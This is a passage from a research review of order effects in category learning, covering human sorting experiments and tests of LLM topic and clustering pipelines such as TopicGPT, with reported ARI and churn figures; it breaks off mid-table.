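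Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied a case closer to a growing list, in which a model repeatedly conditions on its own output. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers in view, and recorded each option's exact probability at each step. In their Llama example, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Supplying five answers that the model had given independently to the plain question removed much of the drift, and additional training reduced it further.

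The early drift reduced accuracy. On one benchmark of commonsense questions, Llama was right 50% of the time when the researchers took its answer from the unaided sequence, and 78% of the time when they either supplied the five answers or asked it only once. A pipeline that builds on a model's first few outputs may therefore be relying on its least reliable ones.

The later stability doesn't show that a taxonomy suits its features. Kim and colleagues note that steady averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Even a process with that property can settle on different results in different runs, as the Chinese restaurant process does because early draws help determine which groups become large. If a pipeline stops adding categories after the first few hundred labels, the categories may suit the features, or they may only reflect the pipeline's first few outputs. A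 single run isn't enough to tell which.

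## Experiments on people who learn categories in different orders

Psychologists have shown the same items to two groups of people in different orders and compared what the groups learned. People who see the same order also differ in what they learn, just as a pipeline's results vary from run to run.

In many of these experiments, the experimenter chooses the categories beforehand and corrects people's mistakes. Nobody knows the right categories for a neural network's features, so experiments without feedback are the closest match to a language model building a taxonomy of them.

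### Sorting without feedback

Anderson and Matessa compared two orders of the same set of items in an experiment that Anderson published in 1990 and Sanborn and colleagues later modelled again. Each item had four yes-or-no features, and the set contained each of the 16 possible combinations once. No two features are correlated across the whole set, so splitting it by any one feature is as good as splitting it by any other. In the first half of each order, however, some splits looked better than others.

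| Order | First eight items | Early pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Front-anchored | 1111, 1101, 0010, 0000, 0011, 0001, 1110, 1100 | Features 1 and 2 always match |
| End-anchored | 0100, 0000, 1111, 1011, 0011, 0111, 1000, 1100 | Features 3 and 4 always match |

In the second half, the two features that had always matched now always differed, which cancelled the pattern. Everyone then received a sheet showing all 16 items and divided them into two groups of eight. Of the 20 people who had seen the front-anchored order, 11 split the items by feature 1 or 2, and 14 of the 20 who had seen the end-anchored order split them by feature 3 or 4. Overall, 25 of the 40 (62.5%) followed the early pattern.

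Sanborn and colleagues describe the result as significant, and the order effect is probably real, but it isn't large. The strength of the result depends on how people would have divided the items without an order effect. There are 6,435 ways to divide 16 items into two groups of eight, so someone dividing them at random would almost never produce one of the expected splits. People like simple splits, though, and if all 40 had picked one of the four features blindly, half of them would have matched the expectation on average, and 25 or more would have done so about 8% of the time.

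Where order did decide the split, it changed the taxonomy completely. A split by feature 1 and a split by feature 3 have an adjusted Rand index of −0.07, so they agree no better than chance. The early items had this influence even though people could see the whole set while they sorted it, which suggests that seeing every item at the end does not necessarily undo an earlier impression.

Clapper and Bower (1994), in *Category Invention in Unsupervised Learning*, studied when people decide that they need a second category. The details here come from their earlier project report, *Spontaneous Discovery and Use of Categorical Structures* (Clapper and Bower, 1992). Students worked through booklets with a picture of an invented insect on each page, under instructions not to look back or ahead. For each insect, they wrote down the features that would distinguish it from the others. The insects varied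 in eight attributes, such as wing shape and eye colour. Five had one fixed set of values in category A and another in category B, and the other three varied freely. Someone who has noticed that five features always come together has little reason to list them all, so people list these "default" features less often as they learn the category.

The first experiment had 30 students in three groups of ten. One group saw 16 A insects followed by 16 B insects (a blocked order), and another saw the same insects mixed together. A control group saw insects whose features mostly varied independently. In the blocked group, the share of default features that people listed fell from 60% on the first A insect to 7% on the fifth, and from 80% on the first B insect to 17% on the sixth. In the mixed group, it didn't fall over the first six insects of either category. Clapper and Bower scored learning as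 the percentage of variable features that people listed minus the percentage of default features. The blocked group averaged 73 points, the mixed group 52 and the controls 20.

But the mixed group caught up, and the two groups no longer differed reliably on a final set of eight insects. In this experiment, the order mainly affected how quickly people found the categories.

In the second experiment, people learned a category better after seeing fewer examples of it. Forty students first saw either eight A insects or four A and four B insects, and then all saw the same mixed sequence of 12 A and 12 B insects. After the first B insect in that sequence, the A-only group listed B's default features 18 percentage points less often than the other group. On that first B insect, the A-only group listed default features 53% of the time, up from 6% on the previous insect, and most of the drop back came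 by the next B insect.

Clapper and Bower propose that people create a category when an item violates strong expectations. Forming those expectations takes a run of similar items. If A and B insects alternate from the start, neither looks surprising, and people may put both into one broad category that is hard to break up later. This would explain why extra B insects impaired learning. If people simply strengthened associations between features that occur together, seeing more Bs should have helped them learn B. *When more is less* (2006) reports two more experiments in which additional training items reduced learning.

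The third experiment started with a single insect from one category, followed by 4, 8 or 12 from the other and then a mixed sequence. The first insect was meant to make people lump the two kinds together. Each group had 12 students. Those who saw a run of 12 insects learned both categories better than those who saw 8, but those who saw 8 did no better than those who saw 4. Even the group that saw 12 seemed to learn less well than the students in the second experiment who had started with eight insects of one kind. The two experiments used students from different universities, though, so this is weak evidence that one odd item at the start can have a lasting effect.

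Follow-up studies used words, which are closer to feature labels. In *Spontaneous Discovery and Use of Categorical Structure* (Clapper and Bower, 1993), people memorized lists of features of invented tree species while a computer recorded how long they looked at each feature. The effects of order closely matched those for the insects. Results were generally similar in further experiments where the default features had occasional exceptions.

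### Learning with feedback

A natural way to categorize a growing list is to start with typical items, so that the first categories suit most later items. *The effects of information order and learning mode on schema abstraction* (Elio and Anderson, 1984) tested this approach on people. Students learned to identify which of two clubs a person belonged to from a description of the person's job, marital status, education, hobby and taste in music. No single feature decided membership. Students studied each club's 40 members in four blocks with feedback, and took a test after each block.

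In the typical-first condition, the first block concentrated on the most common type of member, and later blocks introduced the rarer types. In the representative condition, every block had the same mixture of types as the whole club. By the last test, both groups had studied all the members. The table shows their accuracy on that test.

| Experiment | Extra task during learning | Typical first | Representative blocks |
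|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (15 people per group) | None | 91% | 80% |
| 2 (10 per group) | Describing in writing what determined membership | 86% | 84% |
| 3 (16 per group) | None | 83% | 80% |
| 3 (16 per group) | Marking which features were relevant | 77% | 87% |

The accuracy difference in the first experiment was not statistically significant, but ratings of how typical each member seemed differed reliably in the same direction. A third group studied the same blocks as the typical-first group, but with the concentrated block third instead of first, and scored only 84%. The benefit therefore depended on seeing the typical members early, not just together.

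In the second experiment, which was meant to show more of how people reached their conclusions, the advantage disappeared. Elio and Anderson suspected that asking people to explain the clubs had made them look for rules. The third experiment tested this by varying whether people had to say which features were relevant. Seeing typical members first made people who had to do this perform worse, but slightly helped those who didn't. This interaction was statistically reliable but small, and it didn't appear for the prototypes, the idealized members that Elio and Anderson had used to construct the clubs. They knew of no model that explained both effects.

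These results offer limited support for starting a pipeline with typical features. A language model that has to name and describe each category has a task more like the explicit one, where people who saw typical examples first did worse. Patel and colleagues' pipeline starts with the most influential features, which may not be typical.

Elio and Anderson explained the benefit of typical members partly by their earlier finding that people generalize more readily when similar examples come close together. Medin and Bettger (1994) also studied presentation order, but measured how well people recognized related examples instead of how they sorted them. Whether similar items should come together seems to depend on the material. Mixing categories has often helped people learn to tell similar-looking ones apart. But *Blocking as a friend of induction in verbal category learning* (Sorensen and Woltz,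 2016) found that grouping examples by category helped when the examples were verbal and had little obvious in common.

Order can also change how broad a category seems. Sakamoto, Jones and Love, in *Putting the Psychology Back into Psychological Models* (2008), taught 48 students to sort lines by length into two categories. One contained lines of 60 to 180 pixels and the other lines of 260 to 380, with 25 evenly spaced lengths in each. In one category, the lengths changed gradually from one line to the next, while in the other they came in random order. The program interleaved the two sequences and told students after each line whether they were right.

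The students then classified a 220-pixel line, midway between the categories, and put it in the randomly ordered category 80% of the time. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which one category varied more than the other, 50 students put a midway line in the more variable category 69% of the time. The students in the later experiment therefore seem to have judged the randomly ordered category to be more variable, although both categories had the same spread.

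Sakamoto and colleagues explain this by error-driven updating, in which a learner adjusts a running estimate after each item according to how far off it was. Suppose a learner takes the first line's length as the estimate and moves it halfway towards each new length. If the lengths are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the estimate misses by 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, or 15.3 on average. If the same lengths come in the order 30, 50, 10, 40, 20, the average miss is 19.4. A learner who judges a category's spread by the size of these misses will think the shuffled category varies more. Their full model, with the same settings for both experiments, predicted 79% for the midway line.

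### An early hypothesis that outlives contrary evidence

The experiments so far involve many items. In a number game studied by Thaker and colleagues, seven are enough to produce an order effect. People see example numbers one at a time and predict which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to the same concept. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, describe two orders of the same examples:

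- 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39
- 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39

When 31 comes early, people tend to settle on the rule "numbers around 30", even though every later number is a multiple of 3. When 31 comes sixth, they tend to settle on "multiples of 3" and disregard 31, although it contradicts that rule. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and it was stronger when people had to remember three other numbers while they played.

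Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced these results with a particle filter whose hypotheses come from a language model. Each hypothesis is a short English description with a Python program that implements it. When a new number arrives, the language model generates revised hypotheses from the examples and the current hypotheses. The system then weights each hypothesis by how well its program fits the examples and how short its description is, and draws a new set according to these weights. To imitate the memory task, the researchers cut the number of particles from 70 to 20, which strengthened the anchoring. Their system fitted the human data better than Thaker and colleagues' model, which imitated the task with a cut from 130 particles to 70.

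The evidence about mental load comes mainly from the order in which 31 came late, because the memory task made almost no difference when 31 came early. The match between memory load and particle count is also less close than it sounds, because the researchers chose both counts. But other results in the same paper suggest that people consider few possibilities at a time. When people worked out list-processing rules from examples, a version of the system that made only five proposals predicted their accuracy well, and a version that processed all the examples at once predicted it less well. In a game about hidden rules for arranging coloured shapes, giving the system more computation eventually made it less like people.

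Like a growing-list pipeline, this system uses a language model to propose ideas from earlier ones. However, it can check every hypothesis by running a program, so it can discard a fluent description that fits the data badly. A growing-list pipeline can't check a category called "Code" or "Punctuation" this way, because the category has no program to run.

### What could explain the order effects

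If people hold only a few hypotheses, early items can lead them to discard groupings that later items would have supported. Sanborn and colleagues tested this idea on Anderson and Matessa's experiment. Anderson's rule, which permanently puts each item in its most probable group, followed the early pattern every time. A particle filter followed it 52% of the time with 100 particles and 63% of the time with one particle, almost exactly the human rate of 62.5%.

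A model with one particle fits well because it can't regroup the first eight items when the second half of the sequence contradicts their grouping. But it makes random choices, so its final grouping doesn't always follow the early pattern.

The fit is this close partly by luck, since with only 40 people the data are compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 76%. That range excludes Anderson's rule but can't distinguish one particle from 100. Sanborn and colleagues also found that 100 particles gave about the same order effect as one if the filter favoured probable groupings more strongly, and they didn't conclude that people use a single particle.

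Sanborn and colleagues have stronger evidence that people choose groups partly at random. Smith and Minda (1998) had taught people pairs of categories, each containing an outlier that looked more like the other category. People usually misclassified the outliers at first and learned them later, some people sooner than others. In samples of 100 runs of Anderson's rule, the group that an outlier first joined predicted where it went every time it came up again. The one-particle filter occasionally gives an outlier a group of its own, which later copies of it then tend to join. The filter fitted the data better than Anderson's rule at all 80 combinations of settings that Sanborn and colleagues tried.

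Particle filters are flexible, so a good fit is less informative. Abbott and Griffiths (2011), in *Exploring the influence of particle filter parameters on order effects*, considered two studies in which people judged whether eating a plant caused or prevented an allergic reaction. Both used the same 80 cases, half suggesting that the plant caused reactions and half that it prevented them. In one study, people gave a single rating at the end, from −100 for prevention to 100 for causation. The ratings averaged 17.7 when the causal cases came first and −5.5 when the preventive cases did, so early evidence counted for more. In the other study, a different team asked for a rating every ten cases. Those ratings averaged 58.4 when the causal cases came last and −23.3 when the preventive cases did, so recent evidence counted for more.

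Abbott and Griffiths reproduced both patterns by changing how often the filter redrew its particles and whether it then varied them. A filter that never redrew its particles showed no order effect. To match the first study, they also had to assume that people initially expect causes more than prevention. Because a particle filter can produce early influence, late influence or neither, matching one experiment doesn't show that people reason like one.

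Error-driven updating better explains the line-length experiment. A learner who held only one hypothesis, but calculated each category's spread from all its members, would have had no reason to favour the random category. However, error-driven updating doesn't readily explain why Clapper and Bower's students learned B better after seeing fewer Bs. That result fits a sudden decision to start a new category.

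Another possibility is that people compare each item with the previous one. They would then notice what the items share when both come from the same category, and what separates them when they come from different categories. This could explain why blocking helps with some materials and mixing with others, but the theory is hard to refute unless researchers specify in advance whether a task depends on similarities or differences. It could also explain the line-length results, since successive members of the slowly changing category differed very little. We can't tell from that experiment whether people compared each line with a running estimate or with the last line they had seen.

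A learner could also keep a single taxonomy and reorganize it. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) models how people categorize using Cobweb, a program that sorts each new item into a hierarchy. At each branch, Cobweb can add the item to an existing category, create a new one, merge two categories or split one. It explained the results of several classic experiments at least as well as Anderson's model did. None of those experiments varied the order of the items, so it is unclear whether Cobweb would still show order effects as large as people's, given that it can merge and split categories.

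### Orders worth testing on a pipeline

The table gives the orders that are most worth trying on a pipeline, with examples from the eight invented features in the first section.

| Order | Result in people | Version for feature labels |
|---|---|---|
| Early items that favour one grouping or another | 25 of 40 people followed the early pattern | Start with pairs that share a subject (1 and 2, 3 and 4), or with items that share a form (1 and 3, 5 and 7) |
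| Blocked or mixed | Blocking sped up learning, but in one experiment the mixed group caught up | Present one subject at a time, or alternate subjects |
| Typical items first | Helped in one experiment, and hurt when people looked for rules | Start with labels close to many others, or with a representative sample |
| One contrasting item first | May have made both categories harder to learn | Put one legal label before a long run of medical ones |
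| A contrary item early or late | Changed which number concept people settled on | Move one label that fits only one of two possible groupings |

Presentation orders that favour one grouping early carry over most directly to language models. In Anderson and Matessa's experiment, people sorted items into groups without feedback, and each of the competing groupings was defensible. The same is true when a model sorts the eight features by subject or by form. A researcher can also build these orders without deciding which taxonomy is correct.

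Blocked and mixed orders are worth comparing in language models, but the human results don't predict which will give better categories. Clapper and Bower's students had to learn from the booklet what a normal insect looked like. A language model can already distinguish antibiotics from Python functions, so it may not need a run of similar labels before it separates them. Whether an order is blocked or mixed also depends on which categories the researcher has in mind, because an order that keeps each subject together mixes the forms.

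A single contrasting label at the start could affect a pipeline more than it affects people, because the pipeline's first category is a written name that every later prompt may repeat. The number game suggests testing whether a label's position matters by moving that label and keeping the others in the same order.

Experiments that manipulate human memory carry over less well to language models. The students in Clapper and Bower's experiments were not supposed to turn back a page, but a model that receives the whole list in one prompt can consult any label while it writes any category. An order effect in that design would need another cause, such as greater attention to certain positions or the influence of category names already written. A growing-list pipeline is closer to the students' situation if each prompt contains only the new labels and the current categories. Showing the model every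 label again in a final pass is closer to Anderson and Matessa's sheet of 16 items, which did not remove the order effect in people.

The line-length result is also a poor guide to most pipelines, because a category name has no running average that shifts with each new item. It could apply to a program that updates the centre of each cluster as embeddings arrive, or perhaps to one like *Taxi* that rewrites its category descriptions after each batch. The distractor task has no obvious equivalent in these pipelines, although asking a model for interim summaries would resemble the repeated ratings that led people to give recent evidence more weight.

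In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Clapper, Appel and Alvarez had people invent verbal labels for unfamiliar objects, and assumed that objects given the same label belonged to the same mental category. Researchers could give people and a language model the same written descriptions in the same orders, and compare the resulting partitions without translating one task into another.

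## Tests that reorder, reseed or rerun language models categorising text

Several research groups have shuffled the items that a language model categorises, or rerun the same job, and checked what changed. They used texts such as bills, customer complaints and invented city names, not neural network features. Feature labels are shorter than most of these texts and are written by another model, so the effects may differ in size for features. But the pipelines work much like those that sort features.

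Order can matter even when a model only has to choose between two items. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of numbers, first names or invented city names and asked which one they preferred. They used 50 wordings of the question, which made about 20,000 comparisons per model for each kind of item. Each pair appeared equally often in both orders, so a model that ignored order would pick the first item half the time. With first names, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first item 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash picked it 51% of the time. With city names, GPT-5 Mini picked the first item only 39% of the time.

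A preference like this could affect a growing-list pipeline, because each prompt lists the existing categories in some order. If the pipeline lists the oldest first and the model favours options near the top, borderline items will tend to go to the oldest categories. A model with the opposite preference would favour the newest ones. Like the comparisons, borderline items often have no right answer.

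### One set of bills in two orders

*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) tested a growing-list pipeline on summaries of bills from the US Congress. GPT-4 read a random sample of 1,000 bills one at a time. Each prompt contained the topics found so far, starting with two human-written examples. Each topic had a short label, such as "Trade", and a one-sentence description.

GPT-3.5-turbo then assigned each of 15,242 other bills to one of the finished topics. The order of the original sample could affect these assignments only by changing the list of topics. Pham and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which largely turns off random sampling and so should reduce variation between runs.

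They then changed one thing at a time and compared the new assignments with those from the default run and with the 21 categories that people had assigned to the bills.

| Change | Number of topics | ARI with the default run | ARI with human categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default run | 79 | – | 0.42 |
| Identical rerun | 79 | 0.92 | – |
| Same bills, shuffled | 118 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Different sample of bills | 73 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
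| Three more example topics | 123 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Prompts written for Wikipedia articles | 147 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Shuffling the bills increased the number of topics by about half, and agreement with the default run was much lower than it was for the identical rerun. The bills, instructions and settings were the same, so this looks like a substantial order effect.

Some of the disagreement may arise only because the shuffled run produced more topics. Splitting 39 of the default run's 79 topics in half, while keeping every existing boundary, would also give 118. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) would then be about 0.86 if all the topics were the same size, or about 0.66 if the 39 split topics contained nearly all the bills. Splitting alone could therefore explain most of the drop to 0.63, but only if it mainly affected the largest topics. Pham and colleagues don't report how the bills moved between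 topics.

The run on a different sample produced 73 topics, close to the original 79, but its ARI with the default run was only 0.61. A finer list can't easily explain the low agreement, so some topic boundaries probably moved. The new sample also came in a new order, and it lowered agreement only slightly more than shuffling the old sample did. The order of the bills may therefore matter about as much as which bills the model reads, although this compares just one run of each kind.

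#### Why the result could count as stable

Pham and colleagues describe TopicGPT as stable, and by their standards it was. As a benchmark, they ran latent Dirichlet allocation, the older statistical method for finding topics, ten times on the bills with 79 topics. Pairs of runs had an average ARI of 0.55, so TopicGPT's results were more consistent after a shuffle than the older method's were between ordinary runs. Pham and colleagues also wanted topics useful for analysing documents, and agreement with the human categories had fallen by only 0.02.

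Agreement with human categories is a weak test of whether two taxonomies are alike, however. Suppose people have sorted eight bills into two categories:

- Transport: road safety, rail safety, road funding, rail funding
- Health: hospital safety, drug safety, hospital funding, drug funding

One run sorts the bills into Roads, Railways, Hospitals and Drugs, and another sorts them into Transport safety, Transport funding, Health safety and Health funding. Each run has an ARI of 0.36 with the human categories, but their ARI with each other is −0.17, because no two bills share a topic in both runs. A researcher who compared each run only with the human categories would see the same score twice and conclude that nothing had changed.

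Some of the disagreement may also come from bills that fit several topics. Pham and colleagues examined five documents whose assigned topics differed from the human categories, and judged that each could reasonably belong to more than one. One suited both "Labor" and "Transportation Safety". When a pipeline must choose a single topic, a small change in the list of topics can move such a document to a different one, even if the model's interpretation of the document stays the same.

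#### Gaps in the comparison

The conclusion that order caused the change depends on the identical rerun being a fair baseline, which it may not be. Both runs produced 79 topics. Pham and colleagues attribute the small differences between them to the general unpredictability of the models and to a self-correction step, in which the model retries invalid assignments. Because that step comes after the topics are complete, the rerun may reflect noise in assigning bills more than noise in forming topics, whereas the shuffle mainly affects how topics form. If forming the topics is noisier than 0.92 suggests, the order effect is smaller than it appears.

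Pham and colleagues finalised the default results in August 2023 and the results for the changed settings in October, and OpenAI may have altered its models in the meantime. It isn't clear whether the rerun dates from August or October. But a change in the models alone is unlikely to explain the extra topics, since the run with a different sample is also among the October results and produced fewer topics than the default run.

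The test used only one shuffle of the bills, which is a more basic limitation. The default order was random too, so 79 topics is no more likely to be typical than 118. Further shuffles might give counts spread evenly between 70 and 130, or nearly all of them might give about 80. One shuffle also can't show which topics appear in almost every order and which depend on a few early bills.

The published comparison uses the topic lists from before an optional refinement step, which merges near-duplicates and removes rarely used topics. In the default run, refinement cut the list from 79 topics to 24. In a separate analysis, the unrefined list kept growing as the model read more documents, but the number of topics that survived refinement levelled off after about 600 documents. Many of the extra topics in the shuffled run may therefore have been minor ones that refinement would have removed, but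 Pham and colleagues don't report the refined list for that run. Refinement also would not settle disagreements about the boundaries between major topics.

### Example categories and instructions

In the same experiments, increasing the number of seed labels (example topics) from two to five lengthened the list to 123 topics and reduced agreement with the human categories from 0.42 to 0.33, the largest fall of any change. Pham and colleagues suggest that too many examples may overwhelm the model, and recommend two or three.

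The number of topics is weak evidence that the examples had an effect, since shuffling the bills produced 118 topics without any new examples. The fall in agreement with the human categories is better evidence, because shuffling lowered agreement by only 0.02. The prompts written for Wikipedia articles produced the most topics, 147, but they changed both the example topics and the worked examples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the seed labels.

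Pham and colleagues also illustrate how seed labels set granularity. In a two-level version of the system, they gave GPT-4 "Music" and "Performing Arts" as example subtopics. Under "Engineering & Technology", it then produced "Civil & Transportation Engineering" and "Electrical Engineering". When the examples were "Albums" and "Songs", it produced "Road & Highway Systems" and "Microwave Technology". The examples were all about music, but they changed how finely the model divided engineering. These are single illustrations, not a measured experiment. The example names in Patel and colleagues' prompts, "say a color" and "say California", could also affect granularity, since the second is much more specific than the first.

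Examples may also show the model what kind of similarity to look for. *LLM-MemCluster* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes another growing-list pipeline, whose prompts include a few labelled examples. Without them, the average ARI with the correct categories across six datasets fell from 0.45 to 0.32. The largest drop, from 0.53 to 0.06, was on a dataset whose categories are types of named entity, such as kinds of people or places. This is plausibly because the model could not know to sort by type of entity rather than by topic. The eight invented features raise the same problem, because a model could sort them by subject or by form.

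The wording of the instructions had a very large effect on the number of categories. Zhu and colleagues wrote a relaxed prompt, which tells the model to be very cautious about adding labels once there are nearly as many as the user wants, and a strict prompt, which forbids new labels at that point unless every alternative has failed. On 3,674 scientific texts that people had sorted into 93 categories, the relaxed prompt gave 1,208 clusters and the strict prompt gave 70. Their standard method, which switches from relaxed to strict when the list of labels reaches its upper limit, gave 159. Patel and colleagues' instruction to add new groups only rarely could have a similarly strong effect.

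### Later tests of order

Zhu and colleagues also ran their pipeline on five random orders of each dataset, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the model. The ARI with the correct categories varied with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the dataset. They concluded that the method performs consistently whatever the input order.

This result is about accuracy and doesn't show that the five runs produced similar clusters. The TopicGPT shuffle would also have looked harmless by this measure, because it lowered agreement with the human categories by 0.02, even though the ARI between the two runs was only 0.63. Zhu and colleagues could have measured agreement between orders by comparing the ten pairs of runs for each dataset, without running the model again.

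The variation was not always small relative to the score. On a dataset about relations between entities, the mean ARI was 0.19 and the standard deviation across orders was 0.04. Some of this variation may be run-to-run noise, because each order was run only once.

The pipeline can merge labels at any step and then update all earlier assignments, but it averaged fewer than two merges per dataset, so merging can't explain most of the steady accuracy. Other possible explanations include the labelled examples and the fairly recognisable categories in these texts. A dictionary of features may have neither labelled examples nor recognisable categories.

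#### Two hundred city names

Blumer and colleagues' city names are closer in length to feature labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented a list of 200 names, and another model sorted them into 19 categories. To check whether these categories just reflected positions in the list, the researchers shuffled the names five times and had a model categorise them again, both with and without a hint giving each name's original position. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the new and original categories ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, which the researchers describe as robust recovery.

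The scores are well above chance, so the themes are clearly not just a product of the order. But the scores are also consistent with large differences, which could arise because each of the 19 original categories is an unbroken stretch of the list. Positions 66 to 69, for example, contain Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell, which form a category called Seasons.

The name Greenfield was in the list twice. The model put the first one, between Frostholm and Oakheart, in Landscape and Direction, and the second, just before Brownfield and Greyfield, in Field Colors. It also put Dragon's Tooth in Landscape and Direction, but put Dragon's Breath, which comes later among other creatures, in Mythical Beasts. A name's category therefore seems to have depended partly on its neighbours, even though the model had access to the whole list.

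Shuffling this list also removed information, because Gemini had invented the cities theme by theme and their order was a clue to which ones belonged together. Features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are normally numbered arbitrarily, so shuffling them should remove no such clue. The city result may therefore exaggerate the effect of shuffling features listed in file order. It is more relevant to a list that someone has already arranged, for example by influence or similarity.

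The reported range compares each shuffled run with the original, but not the shuffled runs with each other. If the shuffled runs agreed closely, the original order would be unusual, probably because it has stretches of items on the same theme. If they agreed no better with each other than with the original, the categories would be unstable in general. Blumer and colleagues also report no rerun on the original order, so the disagreement could be partly noise.

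#### A taxonomy built in one order

Brady and Islam (2025), in *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, built a list of topics from one cluster of advertisements at a time, but did not test whether taking the clusters in a different order would change the list. They collected 8,047 political advertisements that ran on Facebook and Instagram in October 2024, and a clustering program placed 4,510 of them in 73 clusters. A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, then read five typical advertisements from each cluster in turn. It answered yes or no to whether an existing topic fitted, and wrote a new topic if none did. This produced 15 topics. In a second pass, the model assigned each cluster to a topic from the finished list.

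The model read the clusters in order of their identification numbers, which are arbitrary. Brady and Islam acknowledge that the taxonomy may be sensitive to this order and leave the question to future work.

Some of the topics may have depended on the order in which the model saw the clusters. The list has separate topics for "voting rights" (13 clusters), "voting" (4) and "election integrity" (3). If the broadest of these had come first, the model might have judged that it covered the later clusters and never created the other two. The list also contains "border security", but no cluster was assigned to it in the second pass. The cluster that prompted this topic must have moved to another one, perhaps "immigration".

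A test would have taken little compute, because one complete run takes about 160 short calls to a model small enough that Brady and Islam ran it without a graphics processor.

### Variation between identical runs

Run-to-run noise can be very large. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer-support records ten times for each of three questions, such as the top five reasons why customers gave feedback. The records stayed in the same order. They measured how much the themes changed between two runs with a score called theme churn:

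churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two answers, and M is the number of themes that match. If two lists of five have one theme in common, the churn is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

When the model read all the records in a single prompt, the average churn was 0.765, so only about a quarter of the themes matched. Splitting the records into ten batches and combining the results gave 0.841. A churn of 0.8 after shuffling the records once would therefore have been no evidence of an order effect.

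These figures probably exaggerate how much the underlying groups changed. A theme that moves from fifth to sixth place drops out of a top-five list, though the model may still identify it. Two themes also count as a match only if a program scores their names as similar enough, so a reworded theme can be counted as new. Bagal and colleagues tried stricter and looser matching, and the ranking of the designs didn't change.

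Churn was only 0.104 when the model drew on a stored taxonomy in which each record already had its themes, and the themes that matched had identical counts in every run. But this stability comes from reusing earlier decisions, including any that depended on the order in which the taxonomy was built. Bagal and colleagues similarly note that a system can repeat a wrong answer.

Noise also depends on the design of the pipeline. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, compared two methods on material from software engineering:

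- TnT-LLM summarises each item, then has a language model write and revise categories as it works through the items in batches.
- CLIMB first clusters embeddings of the items with k-means, then has language models name the clusters and arrange them in levels.

Researchers ran TnT-LLM and CLIMB five times with each of five models on 81 reports of software analysis tools giving inconsistent results. They scored each taxonomy from 0 to 100 for how similar it was in structure and meaning to one made by humans. Depending on the model, the highest and lowest of the five scores differed by 5 to 22 points with TnT-LLM and by 2 to 10 points with CLIMB.

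The number of categories varied by one or two with TnT-LLM, and with CLIMB it didn't vary for four of the five models. This consistency was partly built in, because the researchers specified the number of categories for both methods and set k-means to form that many clusters. The smaller variation in similarity fits the expectation that a pipeline has fewer ways to vary if a program forms the clusters before a language model processes them.

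Across eight datasets, however, language models rated CLIMB's taxonomies almost a full point lower than the human ones on a five-point scale, while they rated TnT-LLM's about the same as the human ones. CLIMB did worst when items that belonged together didn't look alike on the surface. These are again comparisons with a human taxonomy, so two runs could get the same score with different categories.

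#### Early differences that faded

In one experiment, separate runs became more alike as they went on. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces LOT, a method for listing the reasoning traits that distinguish two language models. LOT starts from one pair of reasoning texts, and a simple classifier uses the listed traits to guess which model wrote each new text. When the classifier is wrong, a language model reads the misclassified texts and adds traits to the list. The process normally stops after 20 consecutive steps without a new trait.

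The researchers ran LOT with five random seeds on the same two models and the same coding questions. The runs produced 93 traits in total, which a clustering program grouped into 17 themes. Eleven themes appeared in at least four of the five runs, and only one theme was limited to a single run. After the first few updates, many traits had appeared in just one or two runs, but most of them later appeared in the other runs too.

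LOT samples the texts, so a new random seed probably changed their order as well as the language model's wording. If it did, the result is some evidence that early differences between orders can fade. But they could fade more easily in this task than in a taxonomy of features, because one text can show any number of LOT's traits, and a run can add a trait later if it missed it early on. In a partition, putting "opening brackets in Python code" under Code keeps it out of Punctuation. The classifier's mistakes also revealed when LOT's list was incomplete, and a pipeline that sorts features usually has no such signal. Counting shared themes is a lenient measure, because two runs can list the same general trait but assign it to different texts.

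### Changing the model

The size of an order effect can be judged against the effect of changing the model, which is not itself path dependence. When Pham and colleagues used GPT-4 to form topics, it found 79 in the bills and 31 in a set of Wikipedia articles. They also tried other models, of which GPT-3.5-turbo produced 151 topics in total and Mistral 7B produced 1,418. The other models struggled to follow the instructions, and most of their topics were too specific to be useful.

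Newer models differ less, but the differences can still be large. On a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, Zhu and colleagues' pipeline had an ARI of 0.11 with the correct categories when it used Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.55 when it used GPT-4.1. Across five orders with a single model, the standard deviation on the same dataset was 0.03. The choice of model therefore affected accuracy far more than order did, but it may not have had a greater effect on which items were grouped together.

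Models can also differ in how finely they divide the same material. In Nakashima and colleagues' study, TnT-LLM recovered a similar share of the human categories with all five models, scoring between 0.87 and 0.90 out of 1 on average. But with GPT-5.2 its taxonomies averaged 1.9 times the size of the human ones, while with Gemini 3 Pro they were about the same size, although both models had the same target. Much of the excess may come from one dataset with a four-level taxonomy, where TnT-LLM's output averaged 3.3 times the human size across the five models. The results of an order test on one model may therefore not apply to another, particularly if the second model creates many more categories.

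The table shows what each study varied and whether it included a rerun that could separate order from noise.

| Study | What varied | Measure | Result | Rerun with the same order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Order of the bills, one shuffle | ARI with the default run | 0.63, with 118 topics instead of 79 | Yes, one: 0.92 |
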